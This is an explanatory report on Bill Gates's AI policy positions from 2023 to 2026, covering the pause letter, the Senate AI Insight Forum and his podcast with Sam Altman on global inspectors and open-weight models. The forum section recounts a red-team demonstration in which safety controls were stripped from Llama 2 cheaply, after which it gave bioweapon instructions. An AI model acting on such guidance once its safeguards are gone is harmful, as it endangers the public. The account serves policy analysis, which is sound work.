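# Bill Gates on AI policy, 2023–2026: the Senate AI Insight Forum and his exchanges with AI developers

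## Gates's ties to the AI industry and his views before the Senate forum

Bill Gates co-founded Microsoft, led it as it came to dominate personal computing, and now chairs the Gates Foundation, a charity that works mainly on global health. Lawmakers listen to him on artificial intelligence because he understands software and no longer runs a company that sells it. AI developers listen partly because he has known many of them for years. Gates had been publishing his opinions on AI for six months when Senator Chuck Schumer brought him to the first AI Insight Forum, a closed meeting of US senators, in September 2023.

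### Financial and working ties

Gates left Microsoft's board in 2020 but still invests in technology and talks to the people who run AI companies. In August 2026 he told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that the ones he knew were "basically everybody but Elon", meaning Elon Musk. *A big announcement on AI in Africa* (Gates, 2026) describes his foundation's partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and the government of Rwanda to improve care in health clinics using AI. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and committed another $10 billion in January 2023, two months before Gates's first long essay on AI policy.

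In his essay of 26 August 2026, *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, Gates wrote that his views "are not motivated by the potential to make money for myself," a line quoted in AV Club's *Bill Gates has concerns about all this AI stuff* (2026). According to Gizmodo's *Bill Gates Warns Humanity About AI*, he also said that the profits from his active technology investments go solely to his foundation. He had made the same promise about his climate investments in a May 2025 interview with the Associated Press, which MarketBeat republished, and there put his wealth outside the foundation at a little over $100 billion.

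If Gates keeps the promise, he will not get richer from AI through those investments. The promise does less to remove his interest in the industry's success, because the foundation that receives the profits, which he has made his life's work, does better when technology companies do better. It also doesn't address loyalty or access. In an hour-long interview with The New York Times that August, he avoided criticising Microsoft or any other company by name, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026), a reprint of the Times article. He did concede that he might be a flawed messenger, given his wealth and his record as chief executive of Microsoft, which a federal court found in 2000 to have abused its monopoly. However, the binding rules and new taxes he now asks for would cost AI companies money. His 2023 positions are harder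 to separate from his interests, because what he recommended then mostly suited Microsoft.

### The 2019 warning and the 2022 demonstration

Gates was not an early believer in OpenAI as a business. When Microsoft made its first investment in 2019, he reportedly warned Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, that the $1 billion would be lost. Windows Central's *Inside why Bill Gates expected Microsoft to burn $1B on OpenAI* sets the warning beside what followed. Microsoft's total investment grew to $13 billion, and the partnership brought in revenue of more than twice that sum by 2025. (Revenue is not profit, and most of it came from OpenAI's own spending on computing infrastructure, which Microsoft rents out.)

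Gates gave a warmer account of those years in his March 2023 essay, *The Age of AI has Begun*, where he recalled meeting the OpenAI team from 2016 onwards and being impressed by its steady progress. The two accounts are compatible, since he could have admired OpenAI's work and still thought that investing a billion dollars in it was a bad idea.

Gates changed his mind because of a challenge he set OpenAI in mid-2022, which was to train a model that could pass the Advanced Placement biology exam. American high school students take the exam for college credit. He chose biology because the exam requires critical thinking as well as recall, and he required the model to answer questions it had not been specifically trained for. He expected the work to take two or three years.

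OpenAI returned within months, in September 2022, to demonstrate the model at Gates's house. Its staff gave the model 60 multiple-choice questions, and it got 59 right. It then wrote answers to six open-ended questions. An outside expert scored the whole exam and gave the model a 5, the top mark. Someone then asked it what to say to a father with a sick child, and Gates thought the reply was probably better than what most people in the room would have said. He ranked the demonstration with his first look, in 1980, at a graphical user interface, the technology on which Microsoft built Windows.

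Gates does not describe how anyone checked that the model's training data excluded these questions and similar ones, which weakens the demonstration as an experiment. But he had named the task and predicted when a model would complete it, and he was wrong by years. That is a fair reason for him to revise his views, however reliable the exact score was.

### March 2023: excitement, with loss of control set aside

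*The Age of AI Has Begun* is mostly about the benefits of AI. Gates called the development of AI as fundamental as that of the microprocessor or the internet, and wrote mostly about health and education, especially in poor countries. He argued that markets alone will not produce AI that serves the poorest, so governments and philanthropy have to pay for it and steer it. He wrote only briefly about misuse by people, saying that governments should work with the private sector to limit the risks. He wanted health applications tested carefully and regulated properly, even if that slowed adoption.

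Gates gave more thought to loss of control, the possibility that AI systems act against human interests and people cannot correct or stop them. He granted that it could happen, but wrote that "this problem is no more urgent today than it was before" the advances of the preceding months. He argued that the danger comes from what he called strong AI, software able to learn any task and probably able to set its own goals. Existing models could do neither and did not control anything in the physical world, he reasoned, and the recent breakthroughs had not brought strong AI substantially closer.

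Gates's argument depends on the claim that the breakthroughs had not brought strong AI closer, which he asserted more than he argued for. He also wrote that strong AI might be a decade or a century away. Someone that uncertain about the date has little basis for saying that the most surprising advance in forty years had not changed it. In 2026 he told GeekWire that he used to place loss of control "many years from now" but was no longer convinced.

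### April and May 2023: the case against a pause

About a week after the essay's publication came an open letter that pushed the discussion elsewhere. Its signatories, more than 1,100 of them, including Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, asked AI companies to stop training any system more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. Gates rejected the idea in an interview with Reuters on 3 April, which Pringle (2023), in *‘It won’t solve the challenges’*, reported for Fortune. (Musk had already dismissed Gates's understanding of AI as "limited".)

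Gates first objected to a pause on practical grounds. He did not understand who was supposed to stop, whether every country would agree to, or what the purpose was. He argued that asking "one particular group to pause" would not solve the problems, because everyone else could carry on, and that the world would forgo large benefits. He said it would be better to identify the tricky areas and work on those.

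In May, Gates also told ABC that you are probably hurting yourself "if you just pause the good guys and you don't pause everyone else." *Bill Gates opposes Elon Musk's call to pause new A.I. research* (Bove, 2023) presents his argument that the developers most likely to obey a pause are the ones the public should want in front, so a pause would let people who might use AI for things like cyberattacks gain on them. When the interviewer asked whether he could guarantee that the good guys would get there first, Gates replied that stopping them would guarantee the opposite.

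Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI and by then one of its best-known critics, also declined to sign the letter. He said that if people in America stopped working on AI, people in China would not, and that it is very hard to verify whether anyone is still working on it.

The enforcement point is the strongest of these, and Gates has never dropped it. In August 2026 he wrote that he would probably support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, but that he did not expect one. The other two are weaker than they sound. A pause solves nothing by itself, but the signatories wanted it to gain time for what they called robust governance systems, and the useful question was whether six months would be enough to build any. The "good guys" argument depends on how far behind the others were, and neither Pringle nor Bove reports Gates estimating that. The leaders would lose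 their lead in a six-month pause only to a rival less than six months behind. The argument also assumes that everyone agrees on who the good guys are, which Bove called subjective.

### The extinction statement

At the end of May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American research nonprofit, published the *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence for public figures to sign. It called for treating the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Gates is among the signatories, listed with his private office, Gates Ventures.

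Gates probably signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement after its launch on 30 May 2023. A copy of the center's page from the next day lists the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song directly before Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University, while the later list has Gates between them. The early copy breaks off before the end of the list, so it cannot rule out that his name appeared further down. His signature therefore shows that he endorsed the statement at some point, but it is poor evidence of what he thought in spring 2023. The statement names a priority but no policy, so it is compatible with opposing a pause. Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, who were then running OpenAI and Google DeepMind, also signed it.

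### July 2023: cars, speed limits and the time to correct mistakes

Gates's fullest statement of the year, *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, came out on 11 July and covered five worries: deepfakes, cyberattacks, lost jobs, biased or invented answers, and pupils who let AI write their essays. Gates again left out AI that can learn any subject. He wrote that the questions it raised were profound, but that thinking about them should not come at the expense of more immediate ones.

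Gates cited a precedent for most of the five risks. Email users had learned to recognize "Nigerian prince" scams, and he expected people to learn to doubt videos too, with help from AI that can detect deepfakes as well as make them. Schools had coped with the pocket calculator. He expected AI to affect work as much as the personal computer had, but less dramatically than the Industrial Revolution, and said governments and businesses would have to help workers retrain.

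Gates had a new argument against a halt, based on cyberattacks. AI helps attackers find flaws in software faster, so defenders need equally good tools to find and fix the flaws first. Criminals will ignore a moratorium, so defenders who observe it will fall behind. This is an argument against a ban on *using* AI, but the March letter asked only for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Defenders could have kept using existing models. The pause would also have held back some attackers, because criminals who can't train a leading model themselves depend on what the large developers release.

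Gates built the essay around a comparison between AI and cars. The first crash came soon after the first cars, and society responded with speed limits, safety standards, driving licences and drunk-driving laws rather than a ban. People were better off overall. Gates argued that AI was now where cars had been before speed limits and seat belts, and that there was good reason to think rules could control it too.

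The history is sound, but the comparison assumes that a society can survive the early accidents and that the technology changes slowly enough for legislators to keep up. Making road rules after accidents was tolerable because a crash kills a few people at once, its cause is usually plain, and a law written in response to last year's crashes still suited next year's traffic. Gates wrote in the same essay that AI was changing too quickly for anyone to know what would happen next, and he urged governments to move fast, so he had noticed the problem of speed. He avoided the problem of severity largely by leaving out the most powerful systems. The comparison works well for essay-writing or biased answers, but it is much less reassuring for the "bioterror attacks" that he mentions in passing, where the first accident could be enormous.

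For an arms race in cyberweapons, Gates used a different precedent, nuclear weapons. He suggested that governments consider a global body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear programmes. The purpose of that regime is to prevent the first accident, rather than to learn from accidents. It also depends on inspectors being able to find what they are looking for, and Hinton's doubt about verifying a pause applies equally to an inspectorate for AI.

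Another difference between cars and some AI models is that a manufacturer can recall cars. A company that runs a model on its own computers can similarly change the model or switch it off. But anyone can download, run and alter the trained parameters (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour) of an open-weight model, often called "open source". No one can recall the copies, so the developer can correct mistakes in them only before release. A user with some skill can also remove safeguards, such as a trained refusal to help with weapons.

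Two kinds of rule apply before a model is released. Pre-release evaluation means testing the model for dangerous abilities, such as help with making a pathogen. Licensing goes further and requires government permission to build or release certain models. A government can adopt evaluation without licensing. GeekWire reported that under an order President Trump signed in June 2026, officials ask companies to submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, but the order forbids turning the programme into a licensing requirement.

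Gates proposed neither for general-purpose models in July 2023. He asked governments to build up the expertise to legislate sensibly, and wanted the law to settle which deepfakes are legal and how to label them. He wrote that companies should work "safely and responsibly", but named no authority to check that they did. By December 2026 he had taken a very different position on precedent, calling the comparison of AI with personal computers and the internet "totally misleading" in *My open letter to Congress about AI*.

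## The Senate AI Insight Forum of 13 September 2023

Gates shared his views with senators at the forum two months after his essay comparing AI with cars. The meeting has no public transcript, and public accounts of his part come mainly from Schumer, who ran it, and from guests who spoke to reporters anonymously.

### Why Schumer chose closed forums

Schumer, a New York Democrat who was then majority leader, announced the forums in June 2023. He argued that the "traditional approach of committee hearings" was not enough for AI (Miller, 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*). In a hearing, senators take turns questioning witnesses, who rarely argue with each other. At an IBM event that July, Schumer said he wanted experts "talking to one another" and looking for consensus while senators and their staff "just listen" (VentureBeat, *Senate meeting with top AI leaders will be closed door*).

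Chuck Schumer told Cecilia Kang of The New York Times that he held the first meeting behind closed doors so that debate would be "unvarnished" and no one would "play to the press". Mike Rounds, the South Dakota Republican who led the forum with him, also wanted frank discussion without grandstanding. Rounds said senators would take the guests' opinions "with a grain of salt".

The forums had no power to write a bill. In *Majority Leader Schumer Opening Remarks For The Senate’s Inaugural AI Insight Forum*, Schumer told the guests that senators would listen and learn, then rely on the committees to lead.

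### The guests and the format

Schumer invited 22 guests. The official list has 31 names, apparently because it includes colleagues who came with them, such as Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta. The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group (Schumer, Rounds and their co-hosts Martin Heinrich and Todd Young) published the list in 2024.

The executives included Musk, Altman, Nadella, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and IBM's Arvind Krishna. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, came too. Amazon declined, citing a board meeting. Union leaders and civil rights advocates also attended, as did Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin of the Center for Humane Technology, a nonprofit that campaigns against harmful technology. Deborah Raji of the University of California, Berkeley, who studies bias in algorithms, was the only academic. Early reports of the guest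 list had named no women, civil rights leaders or AI researchers, and AI ethicists criticized the omissions, according to a Washington Post article that the Press Herald reprinted. Even with the additions, around 60% of attendees were from high-profile technology companies, according to Miller.

The guests sat at a long table before more than 60 senators. Each had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choosing, and then Schumer and Rounds led a discussion, according to the Associated Press report *Chuck Schumer says he asked Musk, Gates and others* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). Schumer moderated for three hours in the morning, and Rounds took over after an hour's break. Opening statements from 22 people would have taken more than an hour of the morning, leaving about five minutes per person for the rest of that session.

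Gates was among those who left the room during the first part of the day, according to Axios (2023). The organisers had kept detailed regulatory questions, such as licensing, for the afternoon. No report establishes whether he was present for that discussion.

### What Gates said

Schumer gave the only on-the-record account of Gates's remarks. "Bill Gates talked about feeding the hungry," he told reporters outside the room, according to the transcript *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*. He offered it as an example of "transformational innovation", his term for uses of AI that could do great good and would need some government help. Attendees gave the Associated Press the same account of Gates's remarks. PYMNTS's *Musk and Gates Offer Senate Dueling Visions of AI*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report, reports that Gates told the meeting AI could help address world hunger.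 None of these accounts explains how AI would do so, or what Gates wanted senators to do.

Computer Weekly's *US Congress meeting paves way to responsible AI* also quotes a statement Gates posted. He called AI's potential limitless, but said the world would realise it only if government, companies and civil society worked together to "maximise the technology’s benefits and minimise its risks." Computer Weekly noted how closely this followed Schumer's opening remark that without Congress "we will neither maximize AI’s benefits, nor minimize its risks." The post is good evidence that Gates wanted government involved, but it commits him to very little because it doesn't mention any particular law, regulator or danger.

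Gates's most specific reported contribution was about open-weight models, which guests and reporters called "open source". Bloomberg reported in *Tech Leaders Talk AI During Closed U.S. Senate Meeting*, which appears in Government Technology, that Zuckerberg, Altman and Gates offered "diverging views" on the risks, but it did not specify who took which view. Kang reported that, according to attendees, Gates and Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, raised concerns that open-source AI could lead to security risks. Zuckerberg defended open models. Altman told reporters that some things were "totally fine open source" but that some future models might not be.

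Kang's account is probably right, since it fits Bloomberg's and she attributes it to more than one person. But it is second-hand, and no guest seems to have confirmed it by name. Harris and Raskin described the meeting on their podcast, but the published notes to the Center for Humane Technology's *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023) cover their criticism of Meta's model and don't mention Gates. Concern about security risks also wouldn't mean that Gates wanted a ban. He might have wanted tests before release, limits on only the most capable models, or only to make senators aware of the problem. He discussed open-weight models in his own words in 2026.

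Schumer's office does not appear to have published a written statement from Gates. It did publish participants' statements from the next meeting, in *Statements From The Second Bipartisan Senate Forum On Artificial Intelligence*. The working group's list of participants links to written statements from the later forums but to none from the first. Meta released Zuckerberg's prepared remarks itself, and Gates could have released his in the same way.

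*Top U.S. tech leaders at Senate meeting agree AI regulation is needed* (Hemmadi, 2023) presents the guests' opinions side by side and describes Gates as calling AI's drawbacks manageable. That was the argument, and nearly the title, of his July essay, so he may not have said it at the forum.

### How his contribution compared with the others'

Musk and Schmidt raised existential risks. "If someone takes us out as a civilization, all bets are off," Musk said, according to a person in the room. PYMNTS set this against Gates's remark about hunger under a headline about "dueling visions", but Musk and Gates may not have disagreed. AI could both help farmers and endanger civilisation, and Gates signed the extinction statement, though he isn't reported to have raised extinction at the forum.

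Raji's argument challenged Gates's way of thinking more directly, although no one reported her addressing it to him. She wanted senators to look at systems already failing people, especially those poorly represented in the training data. A person in the room told Kang that she questioned Musk about the safety of Tesla's Autopilot and he didn't respond. She also pointed out that GPT-4's good score on the MCAT, the American medical school entrance exam, did not make it suitable for medical use. Someone would have to test it in a health-care setting, where IBM's earlier Watson system had failed.

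The same objection applies to the biology exam that had impressed Gates, although he had already accepted that health applications needed careful testing. It also applies to a promise to feed the hungry, because a model's information about crops doesn't show whether its advice will work for a particular farmer.

Harris and Zuckerberg had the sharpest exchange on open-weight models. Harris said that his team had needed only $800 and a few hours to strip the safety controls from Llama 2, Meta's open model, and that the model then gave instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find that information on the internet, two people familiar with the meeting told The Washington Post.

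Harris and Zuckerberg could both have been right. Harris's test was evidence that a developer's safeguards can be removed once the weights are released. Zuckerberg disputed whether removing them mattered, given what a determined person could already look up. His reply was plausible for a 2023 model, but it depends on the model adding little to what a search engine provides, so it gets weaker as models improve. Evaluating new models as they appeared, as Altman suggested, would at least check whether the reply still held.

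Supporters of open models also argued that openness improves security. Mark Surman of the Mozilla Foundation, who attended a later forum, told Miller that open systems become more secure because many people look for flaws and fix them. He accepted that AI posed future security risks but called their connection to open source a "red herring". His argument is good for ordinary software, whose users want the corrected version, but weaker for open models, because no one can recall the old copies.

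In his prepared remarks, *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, Zuckerberg (2023) also appealed to the national interest. He credited American companies with much of the recent progress and expected lasting benefits for the country. He thought it better for American companies to set the standard, working with their own government.

### Why the show of hands settled little

Schumer asked everyone in the room whether government needed to play a role in regulating AI, and he reported that "every single person raised their hands." Bloomberg's sources recalled that nearly everyone did. The difference hardly matters, because the question was too general to divide anyone. Guests who wanted a federal licence for every powerful model could agree with guests who wanted a few rules about deepfakes.

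The companies disagreed about licensing. Altman wanted it and Microsoft had endorsed it, but Krishna opposed it and said in a statement that it risked "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they should restrain. Large firms can pay for lawyers and compliance staff, while small firms and volunteers who release open models often can't, so a licence could protect the leaders from competition. IBM preferred rules on particular risky uses of AI. Such rules would not restrain a criminal with a dangerous open-weight model. Licensing could stop the model's release, but it would give officials power over which models anyone may build. No report gives Gates's view on licensing, and it can't safely be inferred from Microsoft's.

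Guests also disagreed about who should regulate AI. Some wanted a new agency, while others preferred existing bodies such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards. Musk thought a new regulator was likely and compared the issue to seat belts, as Gates had in July. Rounds told the guests that whether and how government should regulate AI was still under debate (Elkind, 2023, *Here's what GOP Sen. Mike Rounds told Musk, Zuckerberg, other experts*).

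There was some agreement on more specific ideas. Jalonick and O'Brien (2023) reported earlier that day, in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*, that one anonymous guest saw broad support for independent assessments of AI systems. Attendees also described some consensus on an international agency similar to nuclear regulators. Gates had suggested such an agency in his July essay, but Altman had already recommended one to Congress, and none of the reports connects Gates with the idea at the forum.

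The executives' support for regulation did not last, either. By May 2025, Altman and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who had both attended the forum, were urging senators to take a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness*).

### The critics and the organisers' reply

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, refused to attend the forum, which he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". He objected to inviting monopolists to give Congress "tips on how to help them make more money" and then shutting out the public. His rival plan, proposed with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, was an oversight body that could audit certain AI systems for harms before licensing them. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, attended but complained that senators had to sit without asking questions.

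Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a nonprofit critical of the industry, estimated the combined net worth of the people in the room at $550 billion. She found it hard to imagine that group representing the broader public. Her figure mostly reflects the wealth of a few guests, including Gates, and doesn't show whose advice senators took. The executives' recommendations are better evidence for her worry. *As Musk and Zuckerberg visit the Senate to advise on AI policy* (Confino, 2023) reports that these recommendations "largely tracked with their companies’ interests".

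Schumer replied that Congress needed experts in such a technical field, and compared the process with the one behind the CHIPS and Science Act, the 2022 law that subsidised American semiconductor factories. He also pointed out that he had invited critics of the companies. Raji said the organisers had taken care to make the conversation balanced, "or as balanced as it could be".

The need for experts justifies the guest list better than it justifies the closed doors, since experts regularly testify in public. The organisers reasonably argued that people would speak more candidly in private. Harris attacked Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg, and Zuckerberg answered him, which seldom happens at a hearing. But guests were describing the meeting to reporters within hours, so the public still got anonymous accounts of parts of it. Schumer could also have published the opening statements without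 making the discussion less frank. He had said that future meetings would probably be public, but the whole series stayed private.

### What the forums led to

Eight more forums had taken place by 6 December 2023, on subjects from jobs and elections to copyright and national security. More than 150 experts took part in the series. Gates is listed as a participant only in the first forum. At the eighth, on catastrophic risks, Schumer asked the guests how likely advanced AI was to end in disaster. Some said zero, one gave a figure in double digits, and others rejected the question. According to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023), Schumer said afterwards that he did not expect Congress to be able to legislate in every area, and left it to committees to propose good ideas.

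In May 2024 the four hosts published a policy roadmap, a list of requests to those committees. They wanted the government to raise spending on non-defence AI innovation to at least $32 billion a year as soon as possible. They were much less definite about the disputes from the first forum, asking committees to investigate the differences between closed and fully open-source models and to work out which circumstances would justify compulsory evaluation before release. They encouraged companies to regulate themselves by testing their systems and holding back any that fell short of industry standards. Their recommendations on safeguards included neither a licensing system nor a new regulator. Congress finished its term in January 2025 without passing a general law on AI.

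Schmidt is more likely than Gates to have suggested the $32 billion figure. On the day of the first forum, Schumer mentioned it just after Gates's remark about hunger and attributed it only to "one person". But the senators took the figure from the final report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a federal body that Schmidt had chaired. Everyone at the second forum, which Gates did not attend, endorsed spending at least $32 billion.

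The influence of his reported warning about open-weight models is also hard to trace. The senators put the subject on the committees' list, but Clark and Harris had raised the same danger, and Zuckerberg had made open models his main topic. By December, Schumer (2023) was saying in *Senator Schumer Closing Statement* that competition among open-source developers could, under certain conditions, be a powerful aid to safety. On hunger, Schumer's prepared opening remarks had listed protecting the global food supply among the benefits of AI before Gates spoke.

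## The conversation with Sam Altman and other exchanges, January 2024 to January 2026

In January 2024 Gates questioned Altman about AI safety and regulation on his podcast, *Unconfuse Me*. The 33-minute episode has a full transcript, unlike the Senate forum. Wallstreetcn's *比尔·盖茨对话OpenAI Altman* reproduces the transcript in Chinese and English from Gates's WeChat account.

Gates and Altman recorded most of the episode in autumn 2023, after the forum and before OpenAI's board fired Altman that November and reinstated him within days. Before releasing the episode on 11 January, Gates added a short call in which Altman described his firing and return as "a real moment of growing up for us". Gates told listeners that the conversation would not cover those events, but that they would hear about Altman's "commitment to build a safe and responsible AI".

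### How the model stores what it knows

Gates began by admitting he had been "very skeptical" and had not expected ChatGPT to get so good. It still baffled him, because engineers could see every number in the model and watch it multiply them but couldn't tell him where in those numbers Shakespeare was encoded.

Altman was sure that researchers would come to understand how the model works internally. He compared it with a human brain, which nobody can slice up to watch its connections change, "but this we can perfectly x-ray". He said interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its outputs, had already helped OpenAI improve its models. He admitted that current understanding was low, and found this even less satisfying than ignorance about the brain because researchers can run any test they like on a model.

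The comparison is a good reason to think the research is possible, but it is little help in estimating how long the work will take. Gates was nevertheless "pretty sure" that people would understand the models within five years, which means by late 2028. He was just as confident at Davos that month, in an interview with Fareed Zakaria that CNN (2024) broadcast. He said mathematicians were looking for where a model stores facts and where it stores a writing style. He added that in the meantime developers were having several layers of AI check one another, and that this had made medical systems much more accurate.

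Gates told Altman that understanding the models would make training more efficient and answers more accurate. Neither connected this understanding with safety, although it matters a great deal to a regulator. An inspector who can't interpret a model's internals has to rely on tests of its behaviour, which cover only the situations someone thought to try. Using models to check one another has a similar limit, since they may share mistakes.

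Altman explained how OpenAI managed without that understanding. One researcher had built GPT-1, the first model in the series, with no deep idea of why it worked. The company then found "scaling laws", which let it predict how much better a larger model would be. This was why it had promised Gates a demonstration before training the model. But a developer that can predict a model's general performance can still be surprised by a particular ability, including a dangerous one.

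### The case for inspectors, and Gates's objection

Gates wanted politicians to learn more about AI. He was pleased that about 30 senators had come to a session he attended with Altman. This was probably the AI Insight Forum, which more than 60 senators attended according to other accounts. He said politicians regretted mishandling social media and wanted to do better with AI, but he still wasn't sure how anyone would deal with the polarization social media had caused. He then asked Altman whether it was clear what sort of regulations AI needed.

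Altman replied that "we're starting to figure that out", and warned that it would be very easy to regulate too much. He thought individual countries could settle questions such as copyright, but that a global body might make sense for future systems with 100,000 or a million times the computing power of GPT-4. He suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency as a model.

Gates had suggested the same model in his July 2023 essay, but here he raised a problem with it. He said nuclear regulation works globally because basically everyone wants to share safety practices on the civilian side, which isn't true of weapons. If "the key is to stop the entire world from doing something dangerous," he said, "you'd almost want global government". But he noted that countries already find it hard to cooperate on climate and terrorism, and that people cite competition between the US and China as a reason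 not to slow down at all. He ended by asking whether it wouldn't be hard to enforce even a slowdown that only made developers go "slow enough to be careful".

Gates argued that a worldwide slowdown is probably out of reach because it would have to bind every government, and nobody has the power to enforce that. He had applied the same reasoning to developers in April 2023, when he objected to a pause because those who ignored it could carry on.

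Altman agreed that a slowdown would be "really hard" and proposed a narrower rule. Developers could do what they wanted, but any computing cluster above an "extremely high-power threshold" would be subject to the equivalent of international weapons inspectors. Because such clusters cost so much, he expected perhaps five in the world. Any model on one would undergo a safety audit and have to pass tests during training and before release. Altman said he hadn't been sure this was possible until he toured the world that year and found "almost universal support" among heads of state.

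The narrower rule is easier to police because a few huge, expensive data centres that use a lot of electricity are hard to hide, whereas nobody can watch every programmer. But Altman didn't explain what would happen if a government refused to let the inspectors in, or wanted to use a model that had failed inspection. A head of state can support the idea in conversation without committing to anything. The nuclear precedent is discouraging, because the five countries that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, including the US and China, accept the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections only voluntarily.

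### How the remark became a headline

A week later, Fox Business published *Bill Gates floats 'global government' during discussion of AI regulation*, which presents the remark as a proposal. It introduces the quotation with "Gates agreed, floating the idea of a global government", as if he were endorsing Altman's global regulator and going further.

Fox Business printed his next words, about how hard countries find it to cooperate, but left out his contrast between civilian nuclear power and weapons, and the closing question about enforcement. Without the question, readers can't easily tell that Gates was raising an objection. The article also quoted Altman's reply, "That feels possible to me", but omitted the inspection plan he was talking about.

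Gates brought up global government as something the world doesn't have, to show why a slowdown would be hard to enforce. He did say what he thought a worldwide ban would take, and "You'd almost want" is loose enough that a listener might hear some longing in it. He wasn't against international bodies in general, and proposed one again in August 2026. Axios' *Even Bill Gates was surprised by ChatGPT* (2024), published the day the episode was released, covers Altman's inspection plan at some length but doesn't mention Gates' remark about global government.

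### What Gates left unchallenged

Gates and Altman agreed on most things, including that a slowdown would be hard to enforce and that society would have to adapt to AI faster than to any earlier technology. Gates did not press Altman on the inspection plan. He moved on to whether AI could reduce polarization and left several weak points unchallenged.

Altman never put a number on his threshold. The systems he had described were so far beyond GPT-4 that the rule would not have affected anything OpenAI was then selling. Later in the conversation, he said that OpenAI had cut the cost of running GPT-3 by a factor of 40 in a little over three years and was learning to make smaller models more capable. If developers keep doing that, a cluster below the threshold will eventually produce a model as capable as the ones the inspectors were meant to catch. The inspectors would have to keep lowering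 the threshold, and would soon have many more than five clusters to visit. Altman conceded that smaller systems would sometimes go "probably pretty badly wrong".

He also called AI "an unstoppable technological course", but if inspectors can fail a model and prevent its release, governments can stop at least some of AI's development. Altman may have meant only that progress as a whole would continue, but Gates didn't ask him to clarify.

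Near the end Gates listed three worries about AI far more capable than GPT-4. The first was that "a bad guy" would control it, a danger he hoped would shrink if good guys had equally powerful systems. The second was loss of control. "For some reasons, I'm less concerned about that," he said, without giving the reasons, but he was glad other people were concerned. The third, which he said really "befuddles" him, was human purpose. He enjoys working on malaria, and he imagined a machine sending him off to play pickleball because it could eradicate the disease without him.

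Altman addressed only the question of purpose, which he found the most difficult himself because he too got a lot of satisfaction from his work. As a result, the head of the leading AI company talked about powerful AI for half an hour without having to explain how he would keep control of it.

An anonymous reader commenting on Slashdot's *Bill Gates Interviews Sam Altman, Who Predicts Fastest Tech Revolution 'By Far'* wanted a journalist to do the interview instead, someone who wouldn't "just lob softballs". The criticism has some merit. Gates co-founded Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, and during the episode he gave Nadella "incredible credit" for the companies' partnership. He was also poorly placed to ask about the boardroom crisis, the most obvious test of whether anyone could hold Altman to his safety commitments.

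Zakaria also interviewed Altman on CNN, which allows a rough comparison between Gates and a journalist as interviewers. Zakaria asked why people who were very worried about AI, such as Musk and sometimes Gates, were wrong. Altman answered that they weren't guaranteed to be wrong, and that AI "could go very wrong". He defended OpenAI's policy of releasing models step by step, which he said gave institutions time to work out how to regulate them. Zakaria also asked about the crisis, but Altman revealed little and talked mostly about stress and how good his team was. Zakaria got a plainer admission of risk than Gates did, but Altman was able to avoid the subject of the crisis with both. Gates's question about enforcement was the hardest that either interviewer asked about regulation.

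Gates was less relaxed about the long run than the episode suggests. In another episode of *Unconfuse Me*, which Royle (2024) covered in Fortune that February, he said he would ask a time traveller from 2100 how humanity had "dealt with that challenge", meaning AI.

### Slowing down and open models, mid-2024

Gates went further in a mid-2024 podcast conversation with Andy Sack and Adam Brotman about their book *AI-First*, which Harvard Business Review was publishing in instalments. Sack and Brotman run a company that helps businesses use AI. They had already interviewed Gates, Altman and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind who by then led Microsoft's consumer AI work. Altman had told them to expect AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence within about five years. Next Big Idea Club's *Bill Gates Says Superhuman AI May Be Closer Than You Think* contains the podcast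 transcript.

Gates said there that AI "will reach superhuman levels". In March 2023 he had written that strong AI might be a century away. He now thought the main obstacle was a lack of what he called metacognition, the ability to step back from a problem, decide how to approach it and check the answer. He expected some progress within a year and a full solution later.

Sack asked whether AI was moving too fast. Gates replied that "if we knew how to slow it down," a lot of people would probably consider it, but he agreed with Suleyman's book that companies and governments had no plausible incentive to do so. The host, Rufus Griscom, took this as a subtle way of saying that a slowdown would be good, though he acknowledged that Gates hadn't said so outright. Gates objected only that nobody knew how to slow AI down, a softer answer than he had given in 2023, when he also argued that a pause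 would deprive the world of large benefits.

Gates also spoke on the record about open-weight models, which he called open source. He said that people who defended releasing them would say they might stop "if it gets too good", but he questioned whether they would know when that was and suggested they would put off stopping until the next model. He did not want people with bad intentions to have better AI than the people defending against cyberattacks, war and bioterrorism. Griscom asked whether this meant the most sophisticated models should not be open source, and Gates said "Yeah". This fits what guests at the Senate forum had told reporters about him, and makes their account more credible.

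Gates added that people accept the point in principle but get "less clear" when he asks where they would apply it. He didn't say where he would apply it either. A rule needs some measurable limit, such as a test of whether a model helps people make pathogens. It also needs someone other than the developer to run the test, because otherwise the company that wants to release the model also decides whether it is too capable to release.

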